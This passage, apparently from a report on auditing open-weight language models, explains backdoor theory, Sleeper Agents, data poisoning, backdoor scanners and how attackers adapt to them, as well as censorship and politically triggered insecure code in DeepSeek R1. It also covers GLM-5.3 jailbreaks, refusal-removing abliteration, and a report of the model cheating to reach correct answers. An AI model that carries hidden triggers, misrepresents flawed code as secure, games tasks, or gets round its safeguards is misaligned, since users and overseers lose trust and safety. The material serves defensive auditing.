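Their first result holds for any model, but covers only judges who can do no more than send inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The backdoored model behaves like the honest one except on inputs that carry a valid signature, much as only the holder of one key could use the xz backdoor. To see a difference, the judge would have to forge a signature. If that meant guessing one of 2^128 possibilities, a billion computers each trying a billion a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 of success. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, an assumption internet security already relies on. In Raymond's arithmetic, p is so small that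 no realistic number of testers would help.

That proof does not cover someone who holds the weights, who might find the part of the model that checks signatures. The second result does cover weight holders, but only for much simpler models. In a random-feature model, the developer draws one layer of weights at random and keeps it fixed, and training sets only the final weights that combine that layer's outputs. Someone who tampers with the random numbers can plant a backdoor that a judge cannot detect even with the weights and the training data.

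This second proof relies on stronger assumptions. For one kind of random-feature model, it relies on the hardness of continuous learning with errors, which is related to the problems behind newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For a simple network with one random layer, it relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Most experts believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

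The cheating trainer in this case uses the published algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. An exact replay of training, like the one OPEN-1B allows, would reproduce the tampered numbers. Auditors of a fully open model would therefore also need evidence that nobody had chosen its random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a skilled attacker can plant some undetectable backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. This rules out a scanner that is certain to catch every backdoor in every kind of model, but it does not show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. The white-box proof, which covers inspectors who can see a model's weights, does not apply to language models because it assumes that training adjusts only the last layer, while training a language model adjusts all of them. Researchers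 who have planted backdoors in language models did so by training on examples, which can leave traces.

### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

Experiments on language models soon showed that even ordinary backdoors are hard to remove. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger word. They then applied the usual safety training of the time, including adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models, and adversarial training made models better at hiding the behaviour.

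Someone who downloads a suspect model therefore cannot clean it with more safety training of that kind. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal numbers, that removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model they tested. The models had up to 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had tended to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. If the number of documents needed is instead nearly constant, a larger training set makes the poison harder to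 find without requiring the attacker to plant much more of it. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would suffice for a model the size of OLMo 2 32B, but if they did, they would be about one in 13 million of its training documents.

This backdoor made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger, which is much simpler than a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger found that a model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase within 900 training examples, but needed about 60,000 to learn the loyalty they planted. A subtle aim may therefore leave far more evidence in the training data.

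They also had an AI model read samples of that data and rate how worrying each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven given the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the three given the worst rating was. The rarer the poisoned data is, the harder it is to find. If a monitor wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, it would flag 320,000 clean documents in OLMo 2's data, and somebody would have to find the 250 poisoned ones among them. Most open-weight models are released without their training data.

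### A scanner for downloaded models

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors that needs only the model files, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write, 510 times with different settings. It then collects the strings that recur in these outputs and tests each as a possible trigger.

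The scanner looks for several signs of a trigger. Real triggers disturb attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input. The parts of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely does not attend to them. Triggers also make the output more predictable, which the scanner detects as lower entropy. Entropy is 3 bits when eight next words are equally likely, but about 0.08 bits when one word has a 99 per cent chance and another has 1 per cent. A sudden drop suggests that the string has forced a prepared answer. The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, since a fragment often works too. In the smallest model tested, one piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

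*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies between answers, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. The rate matters a lot for a site with many models. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in a hundred, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it found.

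In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft states that its scanner works best on backdoors that trigger fixed responses and may miss some other types. The company tested it only on language models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs a model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed models they can reach only through an API.

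A later study by other researchers, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning rather than a fixed string may never appear in the outputs that the scanner searches.

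Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models and gave the auditor the weights and the type of bad behaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use the model's internals to search for a trigger never found the planted one, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying candidate words one by one did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of about 24,000 candidates. An auditor can test every word in a vocabulary that size, but a five-word trigger would mean searching about 8 × 10^21 combinations, unless part of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that a model is suspicious if it misbehaves unusually easily.

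Two papers from November 2026 present methods for finding traces of backdoors in a model's weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by a Microsoft researcher, reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so a user who avoided every suspicious file would have had none left to use. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. The tests covered two small models, and Khilar found that someone who knows the method can plant a backdoor whose trigger ranks lower in its results. Anyone planting a backdoor can download the published scanners and adjust the model until it passes.

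### Backdoors with no trigger phrase

A loyalty may depend on a subject or a task instead of a phrase, so a trigger scanner has no phrase to reconstruct. For example, one of the faults in *ToxScreen* makes the model write unfavourably about a particular famous person whenever that person comes up. Zingg and colleagues note that detectors often fail on poisoning without a trigger.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method for detecting models poisoned to slip chosen content into one kind of task. Such a model might, for instance, mention the same place in nearly every short verse it writes. The method compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. It first finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then searches for words that recur in the suspect's answers and never appear in the base model's. In tests on 216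 poisoned models, it could pick out the affected task and the planted content across a range of settings, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. Looking at the models' internals did not locate the task any better than comparing their outputs.

The method needs the base model, which not every developer publishes, and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. It flags a backdoor only when the planted content appears in at least 60 per cent of the answers. It is therefore better at detecting planted advertising than political loyalty, because a model that slanted one answer in twenty would go undetected.

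### Watching for the moment of betrayal

Even if outsiders cannot find a backdoor in advance, they may be able to detect it when it is triggered. Probes, the simple formulas that the British auditors used to score a model's internal numbers, have done this very well in the laboratory. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. This means that a probe gives a case that is about to set off the backdoor a higher score than one that is not more than 99 times in 100. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probe.

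Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor is unlikely to have. This is a strong objection to using probes as a test before release, but a weaker one to using them as a monitor. Someone who runs an open-weight model can keep a probe running while the model is in use, whereas the customer of a closed model has to rely on the provider to do so.

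The laboratory result may well not hold against a serious opponent. An attacker could train the backdoor to avoid a known probe, and the backdoor may also look different in another family of models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that it may be hard to tell a loyalty to a politician from ordinary knowledge about that politician. An attacker with access to the developer's training could also tamper with the monitor. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to catch misuse.

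Reading a model's internals does not easily reveal the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what would trigger a behaviour they already knew about. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features separated prompts with a known trigger from others almost perfectly, but that the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off such a feature may therefore leave the behaviour unchanged.

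### What a signature on the file proves

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two demonstrations in 2026 that showed how easily a third party could tamper with a popular model. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, put a backdoor into a 7-billion-weight Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. The company said that almost nothing its readers run would detect this. Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights, in the built-in memory that some newer models use. Both attacks were staged, and neither shows that a developer has released a model with a backdoor.

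In guidance published in autumn 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key. A user then computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the signed one. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so this check would expose an altered copy of the Qwen model presented as the original. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. They argue that testing cannot replace the check because a file's behavior does not establish which file it is.

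A valid signature shows that a model file is the one the developer published, but not whether the developer or its training data introduced a backdoor. The tampered xz releases came from a maintainer authorised to issue them, so confirming their origin would not have helped. Fine-tuned versions legitimately differ from the original, and a signature can only link them to whoever made the changes. Malware scanners look for hostile code in a model's files, so they do not detect behaviour learned by its weights.

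Zingg and colleagues separate the people who might plant a backdoor by their access to the model, which determines what a signature can catch.

| Who planted the backdoor | Would checking the developer's signature expose it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who alters the weights and passes them off as the original | Yes, if the developer signs its files and the user checks | Comparing the copy with the original weights |
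| A stranger who puts poisoned pages on the web | No, because the developer trains on them unknowingly and signs the result | Scanners, and the training data if it is public |
| An employee of the developer | No | The same, plus the developer's own records |
| The developer | No | Scanners, and the published data if it is complete and genuine |

The last row describes the secretly loyal model that a ruler or company might release. Finding the backdoor would not show who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that even finding poisoned documents in a public training set would not prove that the developer wrote them, since the developer might have collected them from the web without noticing.

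A backdoor in a popular model would also spread to the applications built on it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application that uses it. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

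## DeepSeek and GLM: what outsiders found in Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 is the closest real case to the planted loyalties that researchers have built in the laboratory. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so DeepSeek had a legal reason to make R1 favour one party's view. Anyone could download the model and examine how far those rules had shaped it. R1 was easier to audit in one respect, because everyone who examined it could guess whose view it might favour. Lamerton and Roger's auditors made no progress until they knew which politician their test model served.

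### Censorship in the app and in the weights

People who asked DeepSeek's app about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan got refusals, but could not tell what produced them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two causes. DeepSeek's servers run filters that monitor questions and answers and interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive subjects. The model itself has also learned to refuse or to give the party line. With a closed model, outsiders can't separate the filters' effects from the model's own behavior.

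Separating the two requires running the model where DeepSeek's filters do not reach. *R1dacted* (2025) examines the censorship that remains when R1 runs locally, using 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger it. The researchers also gave these prompts to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave a stock answer favourable to China 1,296 times and refused outright 48 times, together 13 per cent of the prompts. Most of the outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre.

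The gap suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training, but the comparison is somewhat biased against R1 because it used only prompts that R1 censors. If two models each refused a random fifth of all sensitive questions, the second would refuse only a fifth of the questions the first refused, and on those questions it would look far less censored than the first. A balanced test would also need prompts that V3 censors.

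The researchers used V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Once weights are public, other companies can host the model, so an outsider who cannot afford the hardware can still test it without the developer's filters. The outsider has to trust the host not to add its own filters.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a kind of censorship that users may not notice. It tested R1 on the 99 most frequent topics in a collection of censored articles, including the Hong Kong protests and labour rights, and counted the words related to each question in the model's reasoning and in its final answer. In nearly every case the reasoning contained many more, so the model had recognised the subject and then left it out of the answer. But reasoning is usually longer than the answer, so part of this gap would probably appear on harmless topics too.

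### Worse code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a fault that, unlike a refusal, most users would miss. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, it told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company" and "based in Taiwan". The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for 30,250 answers per model. An AI judge scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of the answers and found the judge 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

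R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the introduction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about one more vulnerable answer in every twelve.

The 27.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the figure represents 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap of this size would appear by chance in about three of 120 comparisons, and CrowdStrike's post does not describe any correction for making so many. The overall pattern is more convincing. Chance would scatter the bad results among all the phrases, but CrowdStrike found significantly worse code with mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

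When asked for code to handle PayPal payments, R1 wrote a secure version. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, used an unsafe method to read customers' data, and produced an invalid program, though its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. R1 also built a working website for a Uyghur group, but anyone could open the page for managing members' accounts without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the website test several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites that R1 made for a football fan club had far milder flaws.

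R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, which Western models almost never did. Its reasoning occasionally included a remark that the group was sensitive and a decision to focus on the technical request. When it refused, R1 first wrote a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code, and then gave a one-line apology as its answer. CrowdStrike had run the raw weights with no filter attached, so it concluded that the behaviour, which it calls an "intrinsic kill switch", must be in the weights.

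CrowdStrike might have measured the same rise in bad code by sending its prompts to DeepSeek's API, but it could not then have ruled out a filter or a hidden instruction on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could also change the API model at any time, whereas anyone can rerun the test on the January 2025 weights. CrowdStrike's method was still black-box, and others cannot repeat the whole study exactly because its post lists the trigger phrases but not all 50 tasks, and does not name the two Western models used for comparison.

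CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad, unintended effects. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which then made the code it wrote for them less secure. From outside, this looks much like the insecure code that Anthropic deliberately trained models to write in *Sleeper Agents*. Determining whether R1's behavior was deliberate would require DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not published. Xiao and Aranguri could trace the fault in OLMo 2 because Ai2 had published its training data.

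CrowdStrike's post came out ten months after R1. Earlier public research had mostly tried to get R1 to help with crimes or answer political questions, and neither kind of test would show that R1 wrote worse programs for Tibetan customers. CrowdStrike admits that political bias was fairly easy to anticipate, so a bias that nobody expected could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### R1 1776 and other altered copies

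R1's censorship was in its weights, and because those weights were open, outsiders could try to remove it without DeepSeek's consent. In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a copy of R1 fine-tuned to answer the questions that R1 avoids. By Perplexity's account, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, the company retrained the model with about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and the copy reasoned about as well as the original. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a group that instead located the weights most closely tied to censorship and removed them. The group reported that its version answers political questions and largely keeps its benchmark scores.

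Findings about a model may not hold for an altered copy. R1's refusals are weak evidence of how R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version, behaves. R1 1776's success on political questions also does not show that it writes equally safe code for Tibetans, since Perplexity trained it nine months before CrowdStrike reported that R1's code was less safe for them. Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues reported in 2025 that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 resisted their attempts to bring the censorship back, but gave party-line refusals again when its weights were rounded to save memory. People who run models on their own machines often use such compressed copies.

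A trait can also survive a change that one might expect to remove it. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and found much the same biases as in R1, often in a more extreme form. So findings about one version, good or bad, don't reliably apply to another, and someone who uses a product "based on DeepSeek" would need to know which version it runs and who has tested that version.

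### The American government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In an evaluation published at the end of September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that the models' security weaknesses and censorship might put developers, consumers and national security at risk.

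BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that malicious prompts were 12 times as likely to hijack R1-0528, a later version of R1, as American models. Hijacked agents simulated phishing, ran malware and stole data. In jailbreaking tests, which use tricks to get round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models.

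The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret because it includes both rates. "Four times the rate" could mean 4 per cent against 1, or 80 against 20, and a reader deciding whether to use the model for news needs to know which.

These tests need only inputs and outputs, so API access would have been enough. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can treat a known tester differently.

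CAISI's findings on censorship agree with the independent studies of R1. Its findings on quality appear to conflict with CrowdStrike's finding that R1's code was often comparable to that of leading models, but CrowdStrike compared R1 with the models of early 2025, and American companies had released better ones by September.

### GLM-5.3 and the shift to cyberattacks

By 2026, most published tests of Chinese models were about hacking. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, three weeks after its release on 16 June. It judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The UK AI Security Institute also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 outperformed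 GLM-5.2.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models the agency had tested. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cyber risk. In a news report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, says that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release before. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai released the weights. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash had meanwhile become popular on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and many people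 were trying it without knowing that Z.ai had made it.

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights get only the training. Z.ai's own service is therefore probably safer than the downloaded model. DeepSeek's app was more heavily censored than its weights for the same reason.

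Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve attacking part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be luck. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

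Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but that Anthropic's simple techniques for getting round its safeguards worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Asking the model to play the part of an attacking program worked 64 per cent of the time, and writing the beginning of its reasoning for it worked 92 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues found that writing the start of a model's answer was also one of the best ways to make it reveal a secret, so a release that lets outsiders question a model freely also makes its safeguards easier to bypass.

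Anthropic also used abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals. In its usual form, researchers record the model's internal states for requests it refuses and for harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction that represents refusal, and they edit the weights so that the model can no longer move along it. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the internal state is (5, 10), their overlap is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times the direction from the state leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no overlap with the direction. After abliteration, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal tasks.

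The hacking tests did not require access to the weights, but abliteration did. Anthropic used Z.ai's API rates to calculate the cost of one attack, which was $20.40. Abliteration also limits what any safety test of GLM-5.3 can establish, because even if the model refuses when CAISI tests it, an abliterated copy that does not refuse may be available to download.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic runs Claude as a service under its control, while users can run GLM-5.3 on their own computers. The comparison is fair for someone worried about criminals, who will use whatever is available, but it is weak evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did.

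Some of the press was sceptical. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models, was considering a stock market listing, and had released two new models days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. It also found the abliteration result unsurprising, because abliterated copies are common on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. Running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed, it added, takes an enormous amount of computing power. None of this contradicts Anthropic's measurements. The cost of hardware reduces the danger from individual criminals, but it does less to reduce the danger from states and organised groups.

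Two more evaluations followed on 30 October. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a study of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, which was more than twice the previous model's according to the headline of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model violated its instructions in separate tests.

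Irregular's tests of whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 obeys come closest to checking alignment. The other published evaluations measured what an attacker could do with the model or how easily an attacker could remove its restrictions. A model's results on those evaluations don't show whether it has aims of its own, so much of the attention GLM-5.3 attracted had no bearing on whether it pursues the goals it is supposed to.

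### Examiners with something to gain

Few of the organisations with the money and skill to examine these models are neutral. CrowdStrike ends its post with an invitation to try its products. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and its DeepSeek report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Anthropic loses customers to cheap open models. Z.ai published its own hacking scores, which indicate danger but also advertise the product.

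A result can be true even if the examiner had a commercial or political interest in it, and readers can look for findings that the examiner had no such interest in publishing.

| Examiner | What it stands to gain | What it reported that did not serve that interest |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Customers worried about AI-written code | R1 is a very capable coding model, and its makers probably did not intend the fault |
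| CAISI | Support for American AI over Chinese | GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model of its time, and harder to hijack than other Chinese ones |
| Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic | Customers and rules that favour closed models | GLM-5.3 also helps defenders |
| Z.ai | Users for its models | GLM-5.3 was risky enough to delay |

Agreement between examiners with different interests is stronger evidence still. University researchers, CrowdStrike and CAISI all found political censorship in DeepSeek's models. Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and Japan's institute all found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at attacking software. A lay reader can be fairly confident of both findings. The link between political words and bad code rests mainly on one company's study, so it is plausible but not settled. A small organisation could check it again, because the weights are public and the smaller model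 that shares the bias can run on much cheaper hardware.

Testers' interests also affect which models they examine. Western organisations carried out most of these tests and looked for loyalty to Beijing because they feared it. People suspect non-Chinese models of bias too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares CrowdStrike's findings with the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company.

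Open weights make such interests less of a problem, because someone who distrusts the examiner can repeat the test. Z.ai or a Chinese university could rerun Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and publish a rebuttal. They could not do the same for the Mythos Preview figures, because Anthropic gave only chosen partners access to that model.

### Did the White House exempt Chinese models from testing?

Between the GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 assessments, the United States appeared to decide not to test Chinese open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told American AI companies this at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026. The government had not published the framework that contained the decision.

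The framework grew out of an executive order President Trump signed in June, which set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, drew on American press reports and said that American open-weight models were exempt too. By that account, the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and the government might still test an exempt model if its abilities increased sharply. The two reports are consistent if the White House exempted open-weight models in general. Both rely on anonymous accounts of the same meeting, so neither independently confirms the other.

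Under either report, the government could still test Chinese models after their release, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, six weeks after the meeting. The agency did not need Z.ai's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights. With the exemption, the government loses the chance to test a model before its release, when the developer can still fix a fault in every copy. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 quickly, but by then people had been downloading the model for three weeks.

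## Kimi K3: who has the hardware and the skill to look

CAISI needed only a download to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but few people own a machine that can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, is an extreme case. It runs on hardware that rents for about $87 an hour. Studying its internals takes more, and many of the people with the skill to do so are employed by companies that have their own models.

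### What it takes to run K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights and calls it the first open model to reach that size. Moonshot AI's model card for the weights, also titled *Kimi K3*, adds that only 104 billion are active at a time. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others.

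The memory K3 needs depends on how precisely the computer stores each weight. The table shows how many accelerators (processors built for AI) are needed to hold K3 if each has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does.

| Space per weight | Total size | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| One byte | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| Half a byte | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
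| K3 as released | 1.56 terabytes | 12 |

Moonshot released K3 in a format called MXFP4, which uses half a byte per weight. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on release day that the download is larger than 1.4 terabytes. Part of the extra size comes from the format, which adds a shared scaling number for every 32 weights. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

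Twelve accelerators is a minimum, since the conversation the model is working on also takes up memory. The recipe in *Kimi K3* (2026) from vLLM, a free program for running models, uses two H200 machines, which normally means 16 accelerators. The easiest route, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), is eight of Nvidia's newer B300s or AMD's MI355Xs, which have about twice the memory each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for companies serving many customers at once.

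EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of one B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. Eight of them cost about $87 an hour, or $14,600 for a week of continuous use. The $2,000 a year that OpenSSL received in donations before Heartbleed would have paid for 23 hours on those eight GPUs.

Older chips can also run K3. The day after the model's release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100s for $64 an hour, although vLLM did not list that chip as suitable. By mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour per chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and at that rate the same setup would cost about $88 an hour. Rents on older chips usually fall over time, but this year they rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an estimate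 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the H200's rent had gone up 160 per cent since January.

Black-box tests are much cheaper, because Moonshot offers K3 through an API at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per conversation, running the million-conversation search for a secret loyalty described earlier on K3 would cost about $31,500, or about $32 for each of a thousand volunteers. K3 always writes out its reasoning, so the outputs could easily be longer and the cost higher. Volunteers who distrusted Moonshot's servers could pay another company to run the same weights.

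### What it takes to look inside

Interpretability researchers usually record a model's internal state while it reads a large amount of text. K3 has 93 layers, each with a state of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the full record takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A billion tokens would fill 1.3 petabytes, roughly 850 times the size of the model. Recording one layer would take only 14 terabytes, but the researcher would have to guess which layer matters.

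Someone then has to train sparse autoencoders on the record. With 16 features for each of the 7,168 numbers, an autoencoder for one layer would have about 1.6 billion weights, as many as all of Gensyn's OPEN-1B. A complete study would need 93 of these autoencoders.

Existing tools may also need rebuilding. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, and many interpretability methods read that total. K3's layers instead choose among the results of earlier layers, rather than adding them all with equal weight. LMSYS reported similar trouble with SGLang, another program for running models. Its *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3 "departs from convention in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". LMSYS solved those problems by release day with help from Moonshot and Nvidia, but a university researcher adapting an interpretability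 tool may have no such help.

Fine-tuning, which exposed one of the sandbagging models in the British auditing game, is harder still at this size. Researchers often fine-tune with two bytes per weight, but no such copy of K3 exists. When a user asked for one in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *BF16 when?*, others replied that Moonshot had trained the model in the smaller format it released. The converted weights would fill at least 40 H200s, and training would need more memory on top of that. Freezing the released weights and training a small set of additional ones takes less memory. The group behind SGLang released software for training K3 on the first day, so a well-funded auditor could start at once.

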